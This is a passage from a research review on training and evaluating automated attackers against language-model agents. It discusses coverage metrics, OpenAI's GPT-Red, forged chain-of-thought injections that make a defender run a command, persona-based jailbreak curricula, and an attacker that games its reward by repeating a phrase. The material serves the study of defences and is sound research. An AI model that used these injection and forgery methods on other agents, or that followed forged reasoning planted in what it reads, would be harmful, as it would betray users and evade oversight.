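PISmith's falling score points to a flaw in the measure, because the attacker's coverage can't fall when each new dictionary is built from all the earlier successes plus new ones. The team suggests that repeated strategies may dominate the reconstruction error. The dictionary has only 32 entries, so thousands of copies of a common strategy could crowd out a rare one that the attacker found. The same problem may partly explain RL-Hammer's plateau, and it would be smaller for an attacker that repeats itself less.

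Relying on ChatInject is a bigger limitation. An attacker that could only fake chat formatting might score close to 1, while one that used ten kinds of persuasion might score close to 0. The score measures how well an attacker's strategies match one unseen family, and a fair test of coverage would need many families. The team also warmed up its own attacker on some of AgentDojo's weaker templates, including one called SystemMsg. If SystemMsg imitates a system message, it fakes the source of a text much as ChatInject does, and the warm-up could account for part of the higher score.

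Language models also do most of the judging. One model extracts the strategies, and another grades whether the dictionary explains them. The team hasn't checked the grader's output against human labels.

### Does higher coverage train a better defender?

*PIPETTE* also tests the attackers without relying on the grader. For each attacker, the team trained an agent to resist that attacker's successful injections, then attacked the agent with ChatInject and two automated search methods, none of which had been used in its training. If an attacker has covered more of the target's weaknesses, the agent trained on its injections should be harder to attack.

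The table shows the share of 560 training tasks on which each attacker succeeded at least once, and then the defended agent's worst result against the three unseen methods. The agents learned either by reinforcement learning (RL) or by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains an agent to act as it would have without the injection.

| Target and source of the training attacks | Attacker's success in training | Worst case after RL | Worst case after SFT |
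|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.75% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, *PIPETTE*'s attacker | 70.54% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 27.32% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, *PIPETTE*'s attacker | 41.07% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer and supplied 7,132 injections, compared with RL-Hammer's 4,282. But after reinforcement learning, the agent trained on PISmith's data was much easier to attack. In the worst case, attacks on it succeeded in 19 of only 40 test tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's data. In the other three comparisons, the results differ by only one or two tasks, and PISmith's data gave the better result in one. The data show that a high success rate doesn't guarantee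 useful training attacks, but they are too limited to show that PISmith's attacks are generally worse.

The attacker with the dictionary reward supplied the best training data in all four settings, which is some evidence that the Explainability Score measures something real. But the datasets also differ in size and in how the attackers sampled them, so *PIPETTE* doesn't establish that narrow coverage alone explains why the other agents were weaker.

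An earlier paper by the same team is consistent with this. According to Damianakis and Psounis, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that adding trained attacks clustered on two templates to a defender's training data made the defender slightly worse, raising the success rate of an unseen attack family from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Grids and fixed lists

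Another way to get a denominator is to define the categories of attack in advance. Samvelyan and colleagues introduced Rainbow Teaming for jailbreaks in 2024. It uses a grid with risk categories on one axis and attack styles on the other, and searches for an attack to fill every cell. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a working attack. This measure is easy to understand, and two attackers scored on the same grid can be compared directly.

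A grid of categories has no cell for a type of attack that its designers didn't think of. If an attacker invents a new style, the program has to put the attack in the nearest existing cell or leave it out, and neither adds a category. A full grid can also make a search look finished when it isn't. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that its red-teaming system covered all 9 risk categories and all 12 strategies on its list within the first 500 successful attacks. After that, no attack the system found could raise its count of strategies, however original.

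An "other" category is useful only if the labelling method can assign attacks to it. Tava compared each successful attack with short descriptions of the seven families and labelled it "Other" if its similarity to all of them was below 0.25. He tabulated samples from before training and from the first and last few updates. None of the 6,177 successful attacks in those samples was labelled "Other". The attacker may have kept to the seven families, or the threshold may have been so low that almost any attack would have matched one of them.

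Counting filled cells also ignores how often the attacker uses each one. *ASPIRE* therefore reports two measures of balance across its categories. The Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σ*p*ₖ², is the probability that two randomly chosen successes belong to different categories, where *p*ₖ is the share of successes in category *k*. Normalised Shannon entropy, −Σ*p*ₖ log *p*ₖ / log *K*, equals 1 when the successes are spread evenly over all *K* categories. Two imaginary attackers on a list of 12 strategies show how the choice of measure can reverse a ranking:

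| Attacker | Strategies covered | Gini–Simpson index | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% of successes from one strategy, 1% from each of the other 11 | 12 of 12 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Successes spread evenly over six strategies | 6 of 12 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

A tester who wants a list of weaknesses should prefer the attacker that covered all 12 strategies, even though its balance score is much lower. A developer who needs training data might prefer the more balanced attacker, because strategies that rarely appear in the data could have little effect on the defender.

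### Scoring a trained attacker on a detailed list

Damianakis and Psounis have applied their taxonomy of prompt injections in this way. Their system, AutoPI, prompts an untrained model to write an injection for every sub-technique in the taxonomy and to rework the ones that fail. They tested it on AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B as the target and compared it with three other attackers, including the one that Yin, Jin and colleagues had trained against a series of increasingly robust models.

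With equal compute, the trained attacker succeeded on 84.1% of the cases and AutoPI on 42.9%. In longer runs, the trained attacker's successful attacks used 21 of the taxonomy's 34 techniques, while AutoPI's used 31. More than 99% of the trained attacker's successful attacks included a claim of authority.

The three techniques that AutoPI missed appeared in other attackers' successes, so every technique on the list was part of at least one attack that worked on this target. That makes the list a more meaningful denominator for coverage than a list of ideas would be. But the labels record which techniques a successful text contains, not which ones made it succeed. If an injection combines a claim of authority with a request for a particular format, both techniques get credit even if the format made no difference.

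Attackers that pack several techniques into each text gain coverage quickly. AutoPI's injections carried about two sub-technique labels each, while the other attackers' carried five or six. Coverage figures are hard to interpret without the number of successes behind them. On IPI Arena, a smaller benchmark, Damianakis and Psounis compared eight successes from each attacker and found an average of 13.5 techniques for the trained attacker and 8.8 for AutoPI. With 98 successes each on AgentDojo, AutoPI led with 22.9 to the trained attacker's 16.5.

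AutoPI also has an advantage because it writes its attacks from the same taxonomy used to score it. To reduce this advantage, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label every successful text without knowing which attacker had written it or which technique it was meant to use. Three separate calls labelled each text, and a technique counted if at least two of them assigned it. The labels matched a reference set well, scoring 0.89 for techniques and 0.95 for classes on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the reference set is lenient because a person ruled only on labels that trial runs of the model disagreed about, so mistakes the model made consistently would have gone unnoticed.

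They also replaced the details of each goal with placeholders and compared the attacks by embedding distance, which doesn't use the taxonomy. With one embedding model, AutoPI's attacks were clearly more varied, with an average distance of 0.47 compared with 0.32 for the trained attacker's. With another, the two were about equal. When the comparison left out cases that AgentDojo's standard template could already solve, AutoPI's attacks were more varied with both models. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the trained attacker's attacks are less varied, but the size of the difference depends on the measure.

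The percentage also depends on which sub-techniques are on the list. AutoPI's successful attacks contained 78 of the 132 on the current list, or 59%. If researchers extended the list to 200, the same attacks could cover as little as 39%. And because the labelling model chooses from the list, a technique that isn't on it doesn't count towards coverage. The comparison is good evidence that the trained attacker leaves many known techniques unused, but it can't show whether that attacker also found an unknown one.

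### Removing a block on purpose

The roleplay experiment suggested earlier can also measure coverage. It removes one known strategy from everything the attacker sees, then checks whether the attacker rediscovers it during training. The tester first confirms that the strategy works on the target. Repeating the test for every strategy in an attack grammar shows what fraction of a known total the attacker can rediscover. For example, an attacker that recovers 10 of 34 strategies has found 29% of those withheld from it.

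The attacker's underlying model was probably trained on text about roleplay, so as a control the tester should also draw the same number of attacks from that model before reinforcement learning. If one in 100 of those attacks already uses roleplay, its return after reinforcement learning shows that the process selected a familiar strategy. A strategy that appears only after reinforcement learning would be much stronger evidence of discovery, and one that people invented after the model's training data ended would be better still.

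An attacker may miss a block that it could have found, because it gets no extra reward for finding another once the blocks it already uses succeed every time. To address this, the tester could train the target to resist those blocks, or withhold the reward from attacks that use them. The tester also needs several runs, because attackers trained with different random seeds can settle on different strategies.

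Even a well-run test would probably overestimate how many unknown strategies an attacker can find. A grammar is built from blocks that people have already thought of, and language models have read what people wrote about them. Strategies that nobody has described may be harder to find.

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Tava ran such a test, and *PIPETTE* and *AutoPI* don't include one. *PIPETTE*'s use of ChatInject comes closest, since it holds out a family of attacks that the attackers never saw. But it tests whether the strategies the attackers found can explain that family, not whether the attackers went on to produce it.

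### Estimating what is still unseen

Statistics offers a way to estimate how much a search has missed without listing what is missing. Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 successful attacks by strategy and finds 30 strategies that occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next success uses a new strategy at

*N*₁/*N* = 30/1,000 = 3%,

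where *N*₁ is the number of strategies seen once and *N* is the number of successes.

This is because 30 of the 1,000 attacks use a strategy that occurs in none of the other 999. If the attacks arrived in random order, the last one had a 3% chance of being one of those 30, and so of using a new strategy. The next attack should have about the same chance.

The estimate gives the unseen strategies' combined share of the attacker's successes, but not their number. A figure of 3% could mean about 30 unseen strategies with 0.1% each, or 3,000 with 0.001% each. The estimate also depends on how finely the tester sorts attacks into strategies. If every new wording counts as a strategy, nearly all 1,000 attacks will be unique and the estimate will be close to 100%. If the tester uses six broad classes and has seen each of them many times, the estimate will be zero. A judge that mistakenly gives a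 familiar strategy a new name once in every 100 attacks would add about ten false discoveries and raise the estimate by a percentage point.

The calculation assumes that every success is an independent draw from the same distribution. This assumption fails during training because each update changes what the attacker writes. In Tava's experiment, hypothetical framing rose from 14.4% of successes in the first three updates to 63.2% in the last three. Requests to put the content in another form, such as a summary or a translation, fell from 53.2% to 15.7%. Successes pooled over the whole run therefore come from many versions of the attacker, while the next attack comes only from the latest version.

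The pooled estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose all 30 strategies seen only once appeared in the first 500 successes, and the attacker then settled on a single pattern. The pooled estimate is still 3%, but the true chance that the next success uses a new strategy may be close to zero. If the attacker has instead just learned a new family of attacks, or is rewarded for novelty, the true chance may be well above 3%.

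A tester can avoid this problem by freezing the attacker's weights and drawing a fresh sample of attacks. The estimate then applies to that version of the attacker on that set of goals. But if the frozen attacker has collapsed onto one pattern, no strategy will occur exactly once and the estimate will be zero. That would correctly predict that the attacker's next success will repeat the same pattern, even though the target could have hundreds of other weaknesses that the attacker never tries.

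## Have trained attackers found strategies nobody gave them?

None of the studies described so far withheld a known strategy to see whether the attacker would rediscover it during training, so the evidence on discovery comes from developers' accounts of what their attackers learned. Many of these accounts can't settle the question because the developers supplied the strategies. In *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the largest attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 22% to 68% over 3,200 training steps, but the developers had designed nine ways of disguising a harmful request and given the attacker an example of each.

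OpenAI's GPT-Red is a stronger example. It learned to write text that its target models treated as their own reasoning, a strategy its developers call novel. Two contestants in an OpenAI competition found the same strategy in a different way.

### Training at production scale

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. They used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model, and they know of no larger published training run devoted to safety. They mixed in ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red stayed good at following instructions and using software.

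Each scenario begins with a normal job for the defender, such as searching the web, reading email or repairing code. The training program picks a point where the defender reads outside content, and assigns a goal such as leaking private data. GPT-Red may change only that content, which is usually one tool result or a few unprivileged files. An episode then runs as follows:

1. GPT-Red reads the user's latest message and the original content, and drafts an attack.
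2. It tests the draft on the defender. The feedback can include everything the defender did, the probabilities of its tokens and comments from judge models.
3. It revises and retests the draft until it is satisfied or runs out of time, then submits a final version.
4. The training program gives a reward of 0 if the attack breaks the rules. Otherwise it inserts the attack and lets the defender continue from there.
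5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. The program then updates both models.

The test queries make rare strategies easier to find because GPT-Red can try an unlikely idea, see how far the defender complies, and revise the draft within the same episode. RL-Hammer has to write each attack without seeing how the target responds to a draft.

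GPT-Red can also write and run programs that fill in templates, repeat text or combine strategies, so it can build a small attack grammar. In one published example, the attacker finds a secret four-digit number by querying the defender repeatedly to narrow the range of possibilities. Halving the range each time would take at most 14 queries. A grammar that produces single texts can't express this attack, because each query depends on the previous answer. The attack therefore goes beyond a template, though its search method is standard computer science rather than a new idea.

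### Text that passes for the target's own reasoning

Early in training, GPT-Red wrote crude orders to ignore previous instructions. Later it produced what Wallace and colleagues call a fake chain of thought, a passage written in the style of the defender's own reasoning. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they act, and they normally rely on their earlier conclusions. In the paper's main example, a planted search result contains plausible content followed by a passage that cites a nonexistent policy and concludes that the defender must run a certain command. The defender then refers to the passage as its own earlier thinking and runs the command.

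Wallace and colleagues used a series of smaller runs to examine the order in which strategies appear. The attacker was an internal model without the usual refusals, and the defender was a smaller GPT-5 model. The scenarios came from *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). In each one, a high-priority message sets a rule, such as never revealing a password, and the attacker tries to make the defender break it with a lower-priority message. A short program checks the reply.

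The attacker's success rate in these runs rose and fell repeatedly. According to Wallace and colleagues, it fell whenever the defender learned to resist the current strategy, and the attacker then switched to another. Fake system messages appeared early and forged reasoning only later. GRPO would be expected to produce this pattern because it reinforces a success strongly only when most other attacks in the group fail. But the evidence for the order comes from reading the attacks, and the paper doesn't count how often each strategy appeared over time.

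GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the fake chain-of-thought attacks in OpenAI's test set, while GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

In its July 2026 announcement of the system, OpenAI credits the discovery to an early version of GPT-Red. The final version is weaker evidence because it was trained from GPT-5.5, which had probably already encountered forged reasoning as a defender. OpenAI had been training its production models on attacks from early versions of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The final attacker may therefore have reused a strategy it had learned as a defender instead of discovering it.

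### Who found it first?

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, reached the same strategy from a theory about how models tell speakers apart. A chat model receives a single stream of text, with markers separating the system's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and tool output. Ye and colleagues suspected that models rely more on how a passage sounds than on its marker.

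To test this, they took neutral passages from the web and wrapped each in every kind of marker. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. The passages were the same under every marker, so the classifier could learn only the marker's effect. They applied it to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning scored high as reasoning, as expected, and it still did after they removed all the markers and after they marked the entire conversation as the user's.

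An attacker who imitates the style of a model's reasoning should therefore gain the trust that the model gives its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues had another language model write forged reasoning and placed it in the user's message, a method they call CoT (chain-of-thought) Forgery. On a standard jailbreak benchmark, it raised the success rate from near zero to about 60%, without any training or revision against the target. Even absurd justifications could work, because the models didn't examine them as they would an argument from someone else. When Ye and colleagues removed the characteristic style from the forgeries but kept their content, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

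Ye and Cui developed the attack for OpenAI's red-teaming contest on gpt-oss-20b, and won. Entries were due by 26 August 2025, and a workshop was scheduled for October. Another contestant, ndurner, describes their entry under the name CoT Forgery in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, and names an OpenAI researcher as the host of the closing symposium. The paper, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, appeared in March 2026, and OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July.

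Wallace and colleagues call the attack "independently novel" at the time of discovery and describe Ye and colleagues' work as concurrent, but they give no date for their own discovery. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, GPT-Red's team also told MIT Technology Review that they had never seen this class of attack before. Both statements can be true if the early version found the attack before the contest, or if the team hadn't seen the winning entry. Based on the available dates, the earlier public record of the attack comes from people.

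OpenAI had made a similar claim in December 2025 about another trained attacker, which targeted the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. OpenAI said that a new class of prompt injections had prompted a security update, and Fortune (2025) quotes the company as having seen "novel attack strategies" that were absent from its human red-teaming and from outside reports. Human red-teaming and outside reports are a much better baseline than a handful of benchmark templates. But outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim without the records of its human red-teaming, and Fortune notes that some security experts were sceptical.

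Forged reasoning can also be put into a template. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, attacked gpt-oss-20b by inserting a rewritten request into a fixed passage of compliant-sounding reasoning and repeating the passage many times. Once somebody has noticed the strategy, a tester can add it to a grammar. Almost every strategy can eventually be put into a template, so we should ask whether GPT-Red found this one before it was on the tester's list.

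### Invention or recombination?

The four grades of novelty give different answers depending on how finely the tester divides the building blocks.

| Grade | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | Faking the source of a text is an old attack, and only the imitated speaker has changed | A list that says only "fake the source" doesn't tell a tester to try this speaker or this style |
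| New combination | The main example joins impersonation, an invented policy and false context, all of them familiar | Ye and colleagues' test shows that one ingredient, the style, does most of the work |
| New block | Earlier lists had fake users and fake system messages, but the model's own reasoning is a different speaker with a different kind of trust | Fake users and forged reasoning seem to exploit the same weakness |
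| New goal | None, since the training program assigned the goals | – |

The rewriting test fits the first grade poorly because it treats a change of wording as superficial, and here the attack depends on its wording. Of two texts that made the same argument, one succeeded six times as often as the other. A tester who had already listed "give the model a false reason to comply" would have tried something close to the weaker version and might have concluded that the idea didn't work.

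Ye and colleagues' theory favours recombination. They planted a command in a web page and tried 212 ways of labelling who was speaking. The target obeyed more often when its activations more strongly represented the command as coming from the user. On this account, an ordinary fake user message and a forged chain of thought would use the same mechanism. Both would fall under manipulation of a text's apparent source in Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy.

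The best argument for listing fake chain-of-thought as a new block is that developers may need a separate defence against it. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 to give system messages priority over users and users priority over tools, but it still failed on about 95% of the fake chain-of-thought attacks. Ye and colleagues add that leading closed models now mostly resist the attack by learning to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like theirs, rather than by getting better at recognising who is speaking. The argument would be stronger if OpenAI had also published GPT-5.1's results on equally polished attacks that imitate only a user or a system message.

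Forged reasoning was probably new compared with the lists that testers used in early 2025, though it belongs to an old class of attack. It was new partly because the targets had changed. Nobody could imitate a model's reasoning until models began writing it out before acting, and after that anyone looking for attacks could come up with the idea. That would explain why a trained attacker and a pair of contestants found it at around the same time.

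Training may have selected this strategy rather than discovered it. The attackers began as large language models that had probably read many descriptions of impersonation attacks. They were also reasoning models, so they already wrote text in roughly the required style before every answer, and GPT-Red could sometimes see everything the defender did. The starting model may therefore have forged reasoning once in a few thousand attempts, in which case reinforcement learning made a rare strategy common. Wallace and colleagues don't report how often the starting model used it.

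### What kept the attacker from settling on one strategy

In preliminary experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single defender, and it often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Attackers trained while the defender stayed fixed did better against that defender but worse against others, and they were more prone to collapse. The paper gives no figures for either comparison. Both results agree with what Yun and colleagues found when they repeatedly retrained the target to refuse earlier attacks.

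Training against many defenders encourages GPT-Red to keep several strategies because it can test a draft before submitting it. Suppose there are nine defenders, and strategies A, B and C each work on a different three. An attacker that always uses A succeeds a third of the time, while one that tests all three strategies and submits whichever works always succeeds. Training therefore rewards keeping all three. With a single defender that is vulnerable to A, always using A earns the maximum reward, so the attacker has no reason to keep B and C. The same is true with nine defenders if a fourth strategy works on all of them. So it matters that the defenders are robust to different kinds of attack, as Wallace and colleagues recommend.

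Wallace and colleagues tested this idea in an early run against nine frozen defenders. After training, they took the attacks the attacker had found against each defender and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which they read as evidence of diverse strategies specific to each defender.

The result shows that the attacker adapted to its targets, but it is weak evidence of different strategies, because an attacker could use one strategy throughout and tune the wording to each defender. RL-Hammer tends to use a single pattern for all its goals, yet its attacks also work on some unfamiliar models and fail on others. CoT Forgery is also a single strategy, but it worked on every model Ye and colleagues tried. To show that the nine defenders led the attacker to different strategies, the team would need to label the attacks by strategy and compare the labels across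 defenders.

Wallace and colleagues read repeated attacks on the same scenario and found them strongly diverse. Such variety matters most to a tester who wants several ways of reaching the same goal. Wallace and colleagues call their method "qualitative inspection" and publish no diversity score, and the previous section's examples show how easily a reader's judgment can differ from a measured score. Part of the variety may also come from instructions. In the earlier system that Guo and colleagues built, the prompt explicitly asked an untrained attacker to explore several strategies.

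The paper also prints eight randomly chosen attacks by GPT-Red, each from a different task. At least three contain text presented as the model's reasoning. Others imitate a test harness, a pending tool call and a failed software check. All these disguises misrepresent where the text comes from or what authority it has. GPT-Red also succeeded against a live vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office by using made-up metadata to present its message as coming from a trusted administrator, an even more familiar form of the same trick.

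The direct attacks, where the attacker writes the user's or developer's message, look more varied. In one, the attacker uses a standard technique, encoding a forbidden word so that it doesn't appear literally in the prompt. In another, the attacker pretends to respect a rule about keeping a number secret and asks for a tool to enforce it, which would have to contain the number. This second attack is cleverer, and a tester with a list of personas and ciphers might well have missed it, though it too uses a known kind of indirect request in a new way.

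On one of the instruction-priority tasks, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones, against old defenders as well as new. This suggests that the attacker didn't cycle between strategies during self-play, losing old ones as it gained new ones, although a higher success rate doesn't show how many it kept.

### A curriculum that led back to known personas

In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) show that an attack can be hard to find without being original. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen attacker to obtain instructions for making chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs from two open models, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b. They chose requests for which an attacker without reinforcement learning had failed in thousands of attempts.

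Their solution was a series of targets made from the same model. They first fine-tuned a copy of the target to stop refusing, which changed its original weights *W*₀ by Δ*W*. They then built intermediate versions with weights

*W* = *W*₀ + αΔ*W*,

where α falls from 1 to 0 in equal steps. At α = 1 the target rarely refuses, and at α = 0 it is the original model. With the default of five steps, the attacker moves to the next version as soon as its attacks average at least 60 out of 100 on the judge's scale.

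Burzyński and colleagues tested 12 combinations of request and target, with three training runs for each. The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12, ranging from under 1% to 61% per attempt. Training directly against the original target succeeded in only one of them. The size of the steps also mattered. In a separate test with two steps instead of five, all three attackers reached the original target and then failed.

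Burzyński and colleagues read successful attacks on the reasoning version of Gemma and found that separately trained attackers had arrived at much the same approach. The attacks often cast the target as a professor, tutor or scientific expert and presented the request as coursework or research. Burzyński and colleagues note that these resemble persona attacks other researchers had already documented in 2023 and 2024. Within one run, the attacks moved from openly hostile scenarios to academic ones as the targets became harder to attack.

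An attacker can therefore go from no successes in thousands of attempts to regular success using only known strategies. It presumably learned which persona to use and how to phrase the request for that target. Of the four grades, this is mostly new wording, with perhaps some new combinations. A tester who saw only the success rates might have assumed that the curriculum had produced a new kind of attack.

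The convergence also limits what extra training runs can add. A single-request run costs about $50, so a tester could afford dozens, but they would be of little use if most attackers started from the same Qwen model and ended up posing as professors. In an ablation on another chemical weapon, KL penalty weights β from 0 to 1 gave similar scores. Without the penalty, two of the three attackers lost nearly all their randomness, which again suggests that attackers can collapse without a drop in success rate. With β = 2, two of the three failed before reaching the original target.

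### New goals for known methods

Burzyński and colleagues also trained attackers on eight requests at once and tested them on 39 others. In this experiment, they compared the curriculum with an earlier method, the propensity bound, which samples replies from a weakened target and adjusts the reward according to how likely the original target would have been to give them.

| Training method | Success on unseen requests, Gemma-4-31B | Success on unseen requests, gpt-oss-120b |
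|---|---|---|
| Direct training on the original target | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |

The attackers learned something that carries over to requests they hadn't trained on. This is the fourth grade of novelty, a known attack applied to a new goal, and the new goals are close to the old ones. Direct training also did well on gpt-oss-120b. Burzyński and colleagues suggest that a mix of easy and hard requests can act as a natural curriculum, because what the attacker learns on the easy ones helps with the hard ones.

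Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tried a larger jump between goals in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They wanted an attacker that could take any goal described in ordinary language, including ones that safety classifiers don't cover, such as software vulnerabilities. For each goal, a large language model wrote specific examples, ways of disguising the request and a rubric for judging success. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, received an example and a disguise in its prompt. It was trained with GRPO and rewarded when a judge using the rubric decided the attack had worked.

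| Goals | Same model without training | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 33.9% | 85% |
| Held out | 20.9% | 29.4% |

The trained attacker in the table is the version that did best in validation. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the held-out goals. A judge model scored the first row and fixed detection programs scored the second, so the fall from 85% to 29.4% doesn't cleanly measure how much worse the attacker did on new goals. The gains over the untrained model are easier to compare, at 51 percentage points on the training goals and 8 to 17 on the held-out ones. Every attacker scored zero on some held-out goals because the language model that prepared the prompts had changed the goals' meaning, so the detector tested for something else.

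Longer training sometimes made the attacker less general. Performance on the training goals was best after three passes through the data, but success on some held-out goals peaked earlier. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse on average than the trained model's. Adding a reward for diversity helped in some runs but caused others to collapse.

Padmakumar and colleagues found that the attacks tended to use the disguises in the prompt. Their attacker is useful to a tester who has a new worry but no attacks for it, because the tester can get some by describing the worry. But the tester supplies the new goal and another model supplies the disguise, so the attacker only has to fit them together.

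## Do people, prompted models and search find what trained attackers miss?

People, search programs and language models that haven't been trained to attack can also use feedback from failed attempts. Comparing them with trained attackers helps show whether finding attacks beyond hand-written templates requires reinforcement learning or only feedback.

An attacker's first attempt is a poor measure of what it could do with feedback. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack agents in 21 scenarios. When only the attacker's first turn counted, attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time. Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained model a fixed number of queries to a target. The model succeeded more often when it revised its attack after each response than when it made the same number of independent attempts, especially when it was allowed more queries.

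### GPT-Red, GPT-5.5 and people

OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, so comparing the two shows fairly directly what the training added. Wallace and colleagues compared them on scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which people planted instructions in the data that AI agents read. They removed the human-written attack from each scenario and had each model write new attacks against GPT-5.1.

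With one attempt and no access to the target, GPT-5.5 succeeded about as often as people did on average. It did much better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red tended to test more drafts, but it also succeeded more often after the same number of tests, so the extra tests alone don't explain its lead.

GPT-5.1 may have been a favourable target for GPT-Red, because it rarely resisted direct attacks that used forged reasoning, which GPT-Red had learned to write. This strategy could account for much of the lead, but Wallace and colleagues don't report how many of GPT-Red's successes in the competition scenarios used it.

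They also tested both models as attackers against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, using ten data-theft scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. Each attacker could choose which scenario to try next and use what it learned from one in another. GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. The test was small, with ten scenarios and three runs per attacker, but the pattern matches AutoInject's results, where training helped most against robust targets.

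A further experiment suggests that untrained attackers miss weaknesses that matter for defence. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: an untrained model, an untrained model that could test drafts, and a model that learned alongside the defender. Defenders trained against the model that learned alongside them were the most robust on held-out tests.

The comparison with people is less conclusive. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses. The competition scenarios couldn't show this because they fixed the attacker's goal and where the attack would go.

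OpenAI later replayed the competition's human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and none worked. GPT-Red's own success rate on GPT-5.6 in the same setting was below 4%. The failed replays are good evidence that the training covered what the human attackers had found. But those people had written their attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

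### A crowd against an evolutionary search

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences, four with attackers trained by reinforcement learning and the other eight with people and an evolutionary search. Because no defence faced both people and a trained attacker, the paper can't show whether people find what trained attackers miss, though it does compare people with search.

The trained attacker had five tries per session and saw the target's response and a score after each one. It succeeded on every test request against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks. Against Data Sentinel, a defence against prompt injection, it got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Against a third defence, StruQ, the attacker was rewarded for making the target output a chosen phrase, and it learned to cheat by repeating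 that phrase many times. This exploits a general tendency of language models and reveals little about the defence.

Evolutionary search improves a pool of attack texts without changing the attacker's weights. In each round, the program gave Gemini 2.5 Pro some earlier attacks, with the target's responses and scores from 1 to 10, and prompted it for new ones. It tested these on the target and stored the best in a grid sorted by length and diversity, so that one successful text couldn't displace all the others. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

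This was enough to beat AgentDojo's standard template. With no added defence, the template succeeded in 30% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro and the search in 100%. Against GPT-5 Mini, the figures were 0% and 75%. When the team gave the search a full description of MELON, a defence that compares two runs of the same agent, its success rate against MELON rose from 76% to 95%.

The successful searches tried encodings, foreign languages, unusual file formats and disguises such as fake system logs. From a brief look, the team saw no completely new strategy. An untrained model with feedback can therefore do much better than a fixed template using familiar methods, as RL-Hammer did with training.

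For the human side, the team ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, the results were:

| Attacker | Scenarios solved |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Evolutionary search, one run | 69% |

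People found working attacks in about nine scenarios where the search found none, but most of that advantage came from having many people try. The best individual beat the search by only about two scenarios, and the other two participants who tried all 29 did worse than the search. The search ran only once per scenario, and the team expects that several independent runs would have raised its score considerably.

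A crowd can also succeed because its members try different ideas, which is what a tester wants from it. The published results don't show whether that happened here, because the team didn't sort the human attacks by strategy. The competition also rewarded the shortest successful text, which probably discouraged elaborate attacks.

GPT-Red's win over people is compatible with these results. Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates, while *The Attacker Moves Second* counted a scenario as solved if anyone solved it. A crowd can fail on most attempts and still solve every scenario. The second measure is more useful to a developer who wants a complete list of weaknesses, but Wallace and colleagues don't report it for people.

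### Searching over wordings

Against older models, a template and a simple search were sometimes enough. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) combined a hand-written template with a random search for a suffix that made the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. The attack reached 100% success on many models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, as judged by GPT-4.

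Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) searches over whole prompts. An attacker model writes several versions of a jailbreak, and the program drops the unpromising ones and has the attacker write new versions of the rest. The attacker can revise an attack using the earlier prompts, responses and scores in its context, but it loses this information when it moves on to the next request.

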